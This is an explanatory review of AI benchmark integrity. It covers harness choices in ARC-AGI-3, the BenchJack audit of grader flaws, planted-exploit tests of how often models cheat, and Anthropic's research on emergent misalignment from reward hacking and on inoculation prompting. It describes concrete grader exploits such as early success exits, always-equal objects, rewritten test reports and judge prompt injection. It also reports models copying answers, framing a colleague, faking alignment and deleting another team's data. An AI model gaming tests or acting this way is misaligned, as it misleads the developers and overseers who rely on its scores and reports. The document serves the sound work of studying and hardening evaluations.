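Much smaller systems have also improved. Contestants for the annual prize must publish their software, and it must run offline. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, which had won the preview with 12.58%, won again with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. They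 are still searching, but for the game's rules rather than for a lucky combination of moves.

### What the model can remember

A language model needs software, often called a harness, to play a game. The harness sends the model each grid, passes its moves to the game and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still access. It therefore affects which strategies the model can use.

Suppose an agent discovers on move 5 that touching a blue square turns its symbol upside down, and on move 60 it needs an upside-down symbol. If it still has its earlier reasoning or a note about the square, it can go straight there. Otherwise it has to look for the rule again, and each action this takes lowers its score.

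When OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, it found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that came with them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see about the last 42 grids. On a level that takes people 50 actions, it could lose sight of the first grids before finishing.

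OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the private reasoning and using "compaction", which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 35.2% on the standard setup to 96.7% on the adapted one.

Other harnesses let a model write and run code. In one, GPT-6 Astra played a maze game with guards by writing separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what happens and use it to plan. Their 99% includes second attempts. If Claude Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, they ran the game again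 with a stronger model and kept the higher score.

### Is an adapted setup fair?

The foundation's original policy was to use no special harness, because a harness can contain its designers' solutions. Its evidence came from a harness that researchers at Duke University built around three of the public games. In a version of another game, this harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In yet another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that such gains depend on how well the harness happens to fit a game and don't show how well the model copes with something new.

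That argument is much weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no advice about puzzles and which OpenAI uses in its own products. People also remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so under the standard setup the model lacked something every human tester had. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

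Published scores may not be comparable, because they can come from different setups or different games. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about eleven points. ARC Prize's overall table shows GPT-6.2 ahead, by 100% to 97.72%, but doesn't list the setup behind either score. The Decoder compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure came from the public games, while ARC Prize's list of results uses private ones. ARC Prize's technical report describes the private games as harder, but its current testing policy describes the public games as harder than those it uses to test companies' models.

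Companies can also choose which figure to advertise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% in the foundation's own software. The 99.9% is a score for the model and OpenAI's software together, and a buyer who uses the model with different software may get a much lower score. But the headline goes too far, since the adapted setup let the model keep its own reasoning and supplied no answers.

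The foundation now publishes both kinds of score. The standard score compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted score shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. The foundation still believes that a future AI with general, human-level abilities should be able to solve the games on the standard setup. It also says that Astra's score of 99.9% does not mean it is such an AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

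## BenchJack and Hack-Verifiable TextArena: attacking environments before relying on them

Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation had programs play the games at random to check that nobody could win by luck. That works when an agent can only press keys and click. In many other benchmarks, the agent can write and run programs on a whole computer. Random typing would practically never produce a program that changes the agent's own score, so someone has to look for that kind of weakness on purpose.

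Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, gave this job to a coding agent. Their system, BenchJack, tries to maximize its score on a benchmark without doing any of the tasks. Models had already cheated on benchmarks unprompted. For example, the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the projects' version history.

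### How BenchJack works

BenchJack works in three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent reads the benchmark's code to find out how an evaluation starts, where the correct answers are and how the grader calculates scores. It notes every place where something the tested agent produced reaches the grader.
2. **Flaw scan.** It checks the benchmark for eight classes of flaw and records where each flaw is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects. Ordinary code-checking programs help with the simple cases but miss many errors of logic.
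3. **Exploit construction.** It writes an attack, runs it and keeps improving it until it works on as many tasks as possible.

The attack has to go through the benchmark's official program and can use only the information and actions available to a model during a real test. EA limited its hockey agent to a gamepad's controls for a similar reason.

Wang and colleagues made the score the target because a score is easier to check than a reported flaw. For *GBQA*, for instance, the professionals who checked an AI tester's bug reports had to reject most of them. If an agent gets a nearly perfect score without doing any work, the flaw is clearly real.

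### Eight kinds of flaw

The researchers drew up the eight classes from earlier reports of reward hacking. The comparisons with a school exam are invented:

| Flaw | In a benchmark | In an exam |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share a computer, so the agent can change things the grader uses | The pupil sits the exam in the examiner's office |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the correct answers | The answer sheet is in the desk |
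| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as a program | The examiner carries out any order written in an answer |
| Prompt injection | A language model that grades the work follows instructions hidden in it | A note in the margin persuades the examiner to give full marks |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts any answer that contains the right word or number | A pupil writes down every possible answer and gets the mark |
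| Gaps in evaluation logic | The grader checks something easier than the task, or doesn't count its own crashes as failures | An unreadable answer passes |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes a result that the agent could have written | Pupils fill in their own marks |
| Excessive permissions | The agent can do things the task doesn't require, such as using the whole internet | The pupil has keys to the building |

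These classes overlap. Wang and colleagues list the main flaw in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, as trusting untrusted output, but they also use the benchmark as their example of isolation failure. Its tests run in the same environment as the agent's files, which can change the results, and the grader accepts those results. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark by themselves, but they can make any other flaw much worse.

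The researchers also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers. Six concern isolation, such as whether the grader runs outside the agent's computer and whether the correct answers are out of reach. Four cover how the grader handles the agent's output, five cover language models that act as judges, five cover scoring, three cover evaluation logic and five cover permissions. In the last two, the researchers recommend attacking the whole system before release and reviewing the scoring code while asking, "what if the agent controlled this?" Asking this helps a reviewer consider uses that the designer never intended, such as standing on the mines in Deus Ex.

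Some checks are simple. One is to run an agent that gives only empty answers, since any task on which it scores above zero has a flaw. Another is to confirm that the benchmark counts crashed tasks in the total. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and crashes on the other 40, its score should be 40%. If the benchmark ignores the crashes, the score becomes 67%, and an agent could raise its score by crashing whenever a task looked hard.

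### What the audit found

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks with more than 8,600 tasks in total, including repairing software, using websites, operating a desktop computer and working from a command line. BenchJack got nearly perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary so much that no single attack worked on all of them.

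BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the total is less informative than it looks. In a benchmark with 500 tasks, twenty flaws that each affect a different task would expose 4% of the score, while one flaw in the grader could expose all of it. Isolation failures were less common than some other kinds of flaw, but they tended to affect every task.

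The audit shows that agents could fake these scores, not that they have. BenchJack studies the benchmark's code before it attacks, and its only aim is to cheat. Attackers that know less succeed less often. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to cheat without showing them the graders' code. The models found exploits in 409 of 1,860 tasks across five benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, they found exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks, whereas BenchJack had broken nearly every task in Terminal-Bench.

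### Why some patches failed

Wang and colleagues then gave another coding agent the working attack and the list of flaws, and had it change the benchmarks' code to stop the attack. When they ran the original attack again, its success rate fell to nearly zero.

The researchers also let BenchJack search for a new attack on each repaired benchmark. Only four of the repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among the benchmarks that remained highly vulnerable. Replaying only the old attack, which is also a poor way to check a fix to EA's hockey goalie, would have made nearly all the repairs appear to work.

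The repairs mostly failed where the agent and the grader ran in the same environment. Suppose the grader runs on the agent's computer and reads the test results from a file there. A designer can stop the agent from editing that file, but the agent may still be able to edit the program that writes it or the settings that program loads. Running the grader on a separate computer with its own copy of the tests prevents all of these attacks.

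Wang and colleagues call such flaws "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". CCP had a similar problem in EVE Online and had to change how the game calculated prices, because fixing one bug was not enough.

Repeated patching worked much better on the four benchmarks where the first repair had helped: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. BenchJack attacked each benchmark, the other agent repaired it, and BenchJack attacked it again. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks were hackable in each of the four, and BenchJack could no longer hack any tasks in WebArena or OSWorld.

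Unlike EA's RAID method, this attack-and-repair loop also works without a rule for deciding whether two exploits are the same. Each repair removes the old exploit, so any exploit that still works is worth fixing.

A designer may have to patch a benchmark and attack it again to find out whether it needs a new design. Three rounds of patches made most of SWE-bench Pro's tasks safe from BenchJack, even though BenchJack's main attack on the benchmark had used both an isolation failure and untrusted output. If BenchJack's hack rate falls to zero, a stronger attacker might still find something it missed. A grader that rejects every answer also has a hack rate of zero, so designers need to check that honest solutions still pass.

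### Moving the grader first

Zeng and colleagues built that check into their own loop. They also started by changing the design. For each task, their program runs a known correct solution, records which files it changes, and sets up a separate space for the grader. Only files from the locations that the solution changed can pass from the agent to the grader.

Then a "hacker" model attacks the environment and a "fixer" model repairs it. The hacker can read the grader's code, which gives it an advantage over most agents. The program accepts a repair only if a reviewer confirms that it hasn't changed what the task requires, known honest solutions still pass, and a new agent can solve the task without hints.

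For Terminal Bench, both roles went to GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model. The researchers wanted to know whether a weak model with enough time could protect an environment from stronger ones, since developers can only use today's models to prepare for tomorrow's. They tested the result with stronger attackers. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts by Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks:

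| State of the environment | Honest attempts | Attacks without help | Attacks with published hints | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separate grader only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Separate grader, one checked repair | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| Separate grader, one unchecked repair | 83.0 | 18.6 | 8.8 | 72.5 |
| Separate grader, repeated repairs | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

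Moving the grader made the published hints much less useful, because many of them described routes that no longer existed. But it hardly affected attackers who could read the grader's code, since they could still submit files that exploited how the grader checked them. In one task, the agent had to repair a piece of scientific software, and the program at first passed the whole project folder to the grader, including any tests the agent had put there, which could replace the real ones. The loop then restricted the transfer to the file that needed repair. Even a benchmark with a good boundary therefore needs patches, because the grader still has to receive the agent's work.

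The single repairs drew on up to 15 successful attacks collected beforehand, but were still less effective against attacks than repairs made one after another. The unchecked version also rejected honest work more often, an overcorrection like the deadly rails in Portal.

An informed attacker still succeeds in 63.1% of attempts on the final environments. Across three benchmarks, Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks without help before the repairs. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of those tasks. Some of the 201 may still be exploitable, because an exploit that works one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The maintainers of Terminal Bench have nevertheless adopted an earlier version of the loop to look for exploits in their tasks.

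### Leaving an exploit where agents can find it

Attacking a benchmark shows what an agent could do if it tried to cheat, but developers also want to know how often agents cheat without being told to. To measure this, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, deliberately put exploits into environments and counted how often agents used them.

They started with TextArena, a collection of text games, and chose 21, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. Besides playing the game, the agent can use a small simulated file system, where it can list, read and write files. The researchers planted four kinds of exploit:

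- In 13 single-player games, a hidden file contains the solution.
- In 5 of those games, the code also has a bug that the agent can read about and use. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the game accepts a large disk on top of a smaller one.
- In 8 two-player games, a file reveals the opponent's instructions.
- In the same 8 games, the agent can write text that the game then shows to its opponent.

A program passes every action from the agent to the game, so it can record each use of a planted exploit with certainty. Neither a person nor a language model has to judge whether the agent cheated. The program can't detect exploits that the researchers didn't plant.

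Each of 12 models played sets of three games in a row and could remember the earlier games in the set. The hack rate is the percentage of sets in which the model used an exploit at least once. This makes the rate higher than a count of single games would be. If a model cheated independently in 10% of games, it would cheat in 27% of sets (1 − 0.9³). The results for six of the models were:

| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the code | Reading the opponent's instructions | Writing to the opponent | Average |
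|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest average of the 12 models and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest. Small differences between models mean little because each model played only about 25 sets of the games with a bug, so the difference between 28% and 36% is only two sets (seven versus nine).

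The rates for bugs may also include honest mistakes. A model that loses track of the disks in Tower of Hanoi may make an illegal move by accident, and the faulty game will accept it. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. They still think many cases were deliberate, because some models wrote down the rule before breaking it and many reused the same exploit.

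In a separate test with ten games of Wordle in a row, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. The models remembered earlier games, so after finding the solution file once, they knew where to look. This is a simpler explanation for the repeated cheating than calling it "addictive", as the researchers do.

Models also cheated more when the researchers made a game harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Forbidding exploits reduced cheating but didn't end it. Pressure had little effect, and Claude and Gemini cheated less when told they would be punished or replaced for losing.

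### Does a planted exploit predict other cheating?

The table gives some reason to doubt that a model's use of planted exploits predicts its use of natural ones, because even two planted exploits can give different results for the same model. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sets but opened the hidden solution in only 10%, while o3 showed the opposite pattern.

Two of the same researchers and a colleague tried the method on more realistic work in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026). They added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. They say the note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but it only explains what the files are for, which makes some cases hard to judge. In one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The program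 counts this the same as secretly copying the answer.

With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks. A vague request to avoid unintended solutions cut this to 15.9%, and a ban on reading solution or test files cut it to zero. The same vague request raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 47.7% to 59.8%. Even when the prompt named the folder and forbade reading it, Gemini opened it in 16.3% of tasks. In one run, GLM-5.2 noted that the ban covered reading the files but not running them.

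The researchers then gave four of the models two other tests of reward hacking. On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by cheating, all four cheated in 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, a set of programming problems, none cheated in more than 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. This suggests that a model's rate on one test may not measure its general honesty, but four models are too few to settle the question, and when all the scores are close to 0% or 100%, their order may be due to chance.

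A natural exploit also differs from a planted one in how hard it is to find. The chance that an agent uses an exploit is

chance of finding it × chance of using it once found

Suppose a model uses 20% of the exploits it finds. If it finds a planted file in 90% of runs, it will use the file in 18% of them. If it finds a subtle fault in a grader in only 5% of runs, it will use the fault in 1%. A more capable successor that finds the fault in half its runs would use it in 10%, even if it were no more willing to cheat. The planted file mainly measures willingness to cheat, so the weaker model's result on it would give little warning of this increase. An agent may also guess that an answer left in an obvious folder is a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

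### Shortcuts in ordinary tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used shortcuts closer to those that occur naturally. Thaman copied practices from public benchmarks, such as leaving the grading scripts and extra data where the agent could read them, rather than adding faults. The tasks include cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and measure its performance. It read the checker's code, worked out that the checker never opened the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented results.

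Thirteen models used such shortcuts in 6.5% of runs on average. Thaman then protected the files used for grading, limited what agents could read, checked each step and varied the intermediate results. The shortcut rate fell to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Stricter boundaries around the grader helped most, followed by limits on file access. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding about shared spaces, although nobody in Thaman's experiment deliberately attacked the protected version.

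Training seems to matter as well. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same design and initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 used shortcuts in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a large gap in all four families of tasks. OpenAI's models varied in a similar way, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning.

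This is good evidence of a link, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the cause. R1-Zero also wasn't trained on the examples of good answers that V3 learned from, and those examples might have discouraged cheating. Thaman also cautions that the two models were trained differently.

Harder tasks raised cheating rates for all 13 models, even though the available shortcuts stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. Sonnet's increase is too small to mean much alone, but an increase in all 13 models is unlikely to be chance. Designers who see no cheating on easy tasks may therefore still see it when they add harder ones.

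Natural exploits are also hard to count. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 models that tried 23 cybersecurity tasks from the benchmark Cybench. Reviewers examined each of the 1,518 runs. When models weren't told not to cheat, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, whereas NIST had earlier found it in 0.3% of Cybench logs. NIST's total included unsuccessful runs, but that can't explain most of the gap. Different models and more thorough checking probably also contributed. Explicit warnings reduced cheating considerably, but some models moved from searching the web for answers to probing the software that ran the test, so a warning, like an incomplete patch, can shift cheating to another route.

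### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares 20 models on ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate was 1.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon's was 8.0%.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about the low scores. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its position near the top could easily change. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for their order to change as easily.

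Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly, to include both interfering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A planted answer or faulty test would not reveal that kind of behavior. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

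A model's cheating rate can be very different in another environment. Rogero cites a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the benchmark MirrorCode. Developers therefore can't use a low score from Gray Swan to justify not attacking their own environment.

A low cheating rate offers even less protection in training, where a single success can be enough to reinforce an exploit. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of attempts has a 64% chance of cheating at least once in 128 attempts (1 − 0.992¹²⁸).

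## Anthropic's coding environments: what a model learns from an exploit left in place

An exploit that earns reward in training changes the agent, which may then cheat in other tasks. By contrast, the "ninja solution" that Valve left in Portal affected only the sessions in which players used it.

How much an exploit left in a coding environment matters depends on what the agent learns from it. An agent that fools one set of tests may have learned only a trick. It would be much worse if the agent also became more willing to lie to users or help criminals. Other kinds of narrow training can have that effect. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.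 Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training in one kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, tests whether reward hacking does the same. The team left exploits in real coding environments and let a model learn to use them.

### Three exploits and six tests

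The researchers had to make sure the model knew about the exploits. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to find any without help. The experiment therefore shows what happens once a model knows of an exploit, but gives little evidence of how soon it would discover one.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the design, which they repeated at the UK AI Security Institute:

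1. The researchers told the model about three exploits. In one version, they took a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, and trained it further on invented documents describing the exploits. In another, they put hints in the prompt.
2. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own production environments, where the exploits worked.
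3. They gave it six tests of misalignment that had nothing to do with those tasks, and compared it with a model that had never learned to hack.

All three exploits are simple. A program can exit with a success signal before the tests run, return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, or change the test report to "passed".

In one of the six tests, the model is a trading assistant at an investment firm. It learns from emails that the board will expand the AI trading programme if the firm catches one more human manager breaking the rules (Jose and Stastny, 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*). The model can frame a colleague by inventing a violation, which nothing in a programming task would teach it to do.

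### How far the behaviour spread

Anthropic's model became more misaligned on all the tests and more willing to cooperate with malicious people. Some of its behaviour would have undermined human oversight. When it was asked simple questions, such as what its goals were, its reasoning involved pretending to be aligned in half of its answers.

According to Golechha and colleagues, the model's misalignment score rose when reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using what it had read in the documents. The documents alone did not raise the score.

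Anthropic then tried ordinary safety training, in which a model earns reward for answers that people prefer. Dubiński and colleagues report that this removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model had to act as an agent. A developer who checked only conversations would have thought the problem was solved. Safety training on more varied situations worked better.

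### Telling the model that it may cheat

Another remedy left both the exploits and the reward in place and changed only the instructions. Inoculation prompting tells a model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed, then leaves that text out when people use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues compared several instructions, whose wording *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reproduces. In paraphrase, they were:

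| Instruction | What the model reads during training |
|---|---|
| Please hack | Use exploits whenever you can, because this helps us find weaknesses in our environments |
| Hacking is okay | Your only task is to make the grading script pass |
| Neutral | Language models have used these exploits in training |
| Don't hack | Exploits are undesirable, so solve the problem normally |
| Hacking is misaligned | Only a dangerously misaligned AI would use these exploits |

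The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that forbidding the exploits produced the most misalignment and permitting them produced the least. Giving permission, a technique called inoculation, cut misalignment by 75% to 90%, though the model still used the exploits.

Telling a model "please hack" encourages it to hack more. Anthropic found that the milder "hacking is okay" was about as effective against the wider misalignment. It recommended wording of that kind and began using the technique to train Claude.

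The proposed explanation is that models learn from text in which cheating tends to go with other bad conduct, so a model that cheats can move from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", as Golechha and colleagues put it. Permission removes the reason for taking that step, much as someone a bank pays to pick its locks has no reason to think of themselves as a burglar. A prohibition strengthens that reason, because the model can then earn the reward only by disobeying, and training reinforces disobedience along with the exploit.

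Two teams had published the method a month earlier, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers and colleagues (2025) proposed choosing instructions by how strongly they bring out the unwanted behaviour before training. In four settings, the correlation between that strength and the protection the instruction gave ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The lowest correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation (0.57² = 0.32), so a developer still has to try several instructions. Tan and colleagues (2025) found that calling the model malicious almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code, while calling it evil worked somewhat less well.

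### Attempts to repeat the result

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the original experiment, because the model and the environments are private. Researchers have instead tried to reproduce its results with models anyone can download.

Golechha and colleagues published their attempt in March 2026. Their models learned to hack fairly reliably, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. One small Olmo model that had learned about the exploits from documents framed its colleague in 65% of attempts, but misbehaved in no more than 5.5% on each of the other three tests they kept. When they repeated the same training, the framing rate was 39%. The framing test accounted for 65 of the first model's 77 percentage points across the four tests, so an average score would hide most of this variation. Permission did not clearly help either, and models that had received it had the highest rates on two tests.

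Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Llama 3.3 70B. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that a correct program would fail and an exploit would pass. Models that learned to hack without permission became more misaligned. Models that had permission also learned to hack, but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misalignment when they trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b in varied environments without describing any exploits. The models still found many exploits, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before using one. Both models also used exploits in new coding environments, but they tended to try one and then stop.

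| Models | How they learned of the exploits | Wider misalignment | Effect of permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | Documents or hints | Strong on all tests | Cut it by 75–90% |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Documents or hints | Inconsistent | No clear benefit |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Hints | Clear | Brought it close to that of models that never hacked |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | Found them in training | Almost none | Not applicable |

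These two models did become misaligned in this way when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them on examples of insecure code, so the last row doesn't show that they can't. Perhaps documents and hints lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single, disreputable kind of act, while a model that picks up tricks one by one learns only the techniques. The variety of exploits may matter too. These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differ in several ways.

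The published record may also make the effect look more common than it is. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post knew of several unpublished attempts that had failed.

One commenter on Jose's *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (2026) also doubts that Anthropic's three exploits are realistic, because they are obvious in the code. A more natural cheat, the commenter argues, looks like a lazy attempt at a solution with a few lines added to pass particular tests. Jose found that simple inoculation prompts worked in toy experiments but did not scale beyond them.

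A model can also change in ways that these misalignment tests don't measure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) measures how far a model's behaviour shifts towards what it believes the grader prefers. Training GPT-OSS 120b to cheat on tests raised that shift from 33 to 86 percentage points. Even if such a model never praises a dictator, its behaviour depends heavily on what it thinks will score well.

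### Is permission what does the work?

If a model only needs to believe that hacking is acceptable, developers could teach it that belief in advance. Jose and Stastny tried this with about 56,000 synthetic documents describing reward hacking as a useful way to find and repair weak environments. The model appeared to accept the idea, as it praised reward hacking, defended it in debates and rated its own hacks more favourably.

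Reinforcement learning then made it more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, so if the documents had made no difference, those four would have had a 1 in 126 chance of scoring highest. The documents had raised misalignment on one test before reinforcement learning, but the gap remained when the researchers left that test out.

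Jose and Stastny also wrote documents linking reward hacking to a particular school of ethics that the model had not previously associated with it. After learning to hack, the model trained on these documents did give more answers in line with that school. They conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, at least at this scale, since pretraining uses at least a thousand times as much text. The experiment also shows that a model's stated opinion of cheating is a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will change it.

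Yudelson and Ivanov tested the explanation by telling a model, in very strong terms, never to hack. The reward dipped briefly, then recovered as the model resumed hacking. Under the proposed explanation, hacking despite this instruction should have led to the worst misalignment, yet no wider misalignment followed. The model never mentions the prohibition in the transcripts, so it may have learned to ignore it without treating that as disobedience.

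Another possibility is that the model learns to connect its behaviour with the instruction itself. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that even arbitrary text that is always present in training can keep a learned trait from appearing when the text is absent. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* describes a method that works without any permission. During training, it attaches a small set of extra weights that already carries the bad trait, and the paper reports that this suppresses the trait more strongly than prompts do.

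But this can't fully explain Anthropic's result, because the prohibitions were also fixed texts that appeared only in training. If any such text gave the same protection, "don't hack" would have worked as well as "hacking is okay".

### Bad behaviour that returns with a cue

If a model has learned to associate bad behaviour with a piece of text, similar text may bring that behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues demonstrated this general problem by training GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were ordinary and 20% were fish recipes containing poison. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead.

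Inoculated models also have such cues. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could still bring out misalignment in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues got the same effect by telling such a model to be truth-seeking. In one experiment, inoculated models that saw the inoculation text took on an unwanted persona more often than models that had never been inoculated.

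Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts and reasoned in writing before answering, both of which reduce this problem. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, misalignment under the exact inoculation text fell from 21.6% to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers instead of another model's. Under texts that were similar but not identical, misalignment disappeared. For another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, training on written reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. These experiments used supervised training, in which a model imitates examples, so the rates under reinforcement learning could differ.

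A prompt's wording only partly predicts whether it will cue the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were more likely to bring the behaviour back when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training, even after accounting for how similar the texts looked. The evidence is a correlation from two behaviours in one family of models, but a developer who has used inoculation should at least test the model with the inoculation text, its opposite and prompts that resemble the training tasks.

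### Deciding what to do with an exploit during training

An exploit that looks harmless may be unsafe to leave in place. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on examples of low-stakes cheating. The models then cheated in new ways, and some became more broadly misaligned.

Even an exploit that did nothing to a model's character would spoil the lesson. Jose and Stastny trained their models with GRPO, a method that gives a model several attempts at a task and compares each reward with the group's average. In its simplest form, the adjustment for an attempt with reward *r* is proportional to

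*r* − average reward of the group

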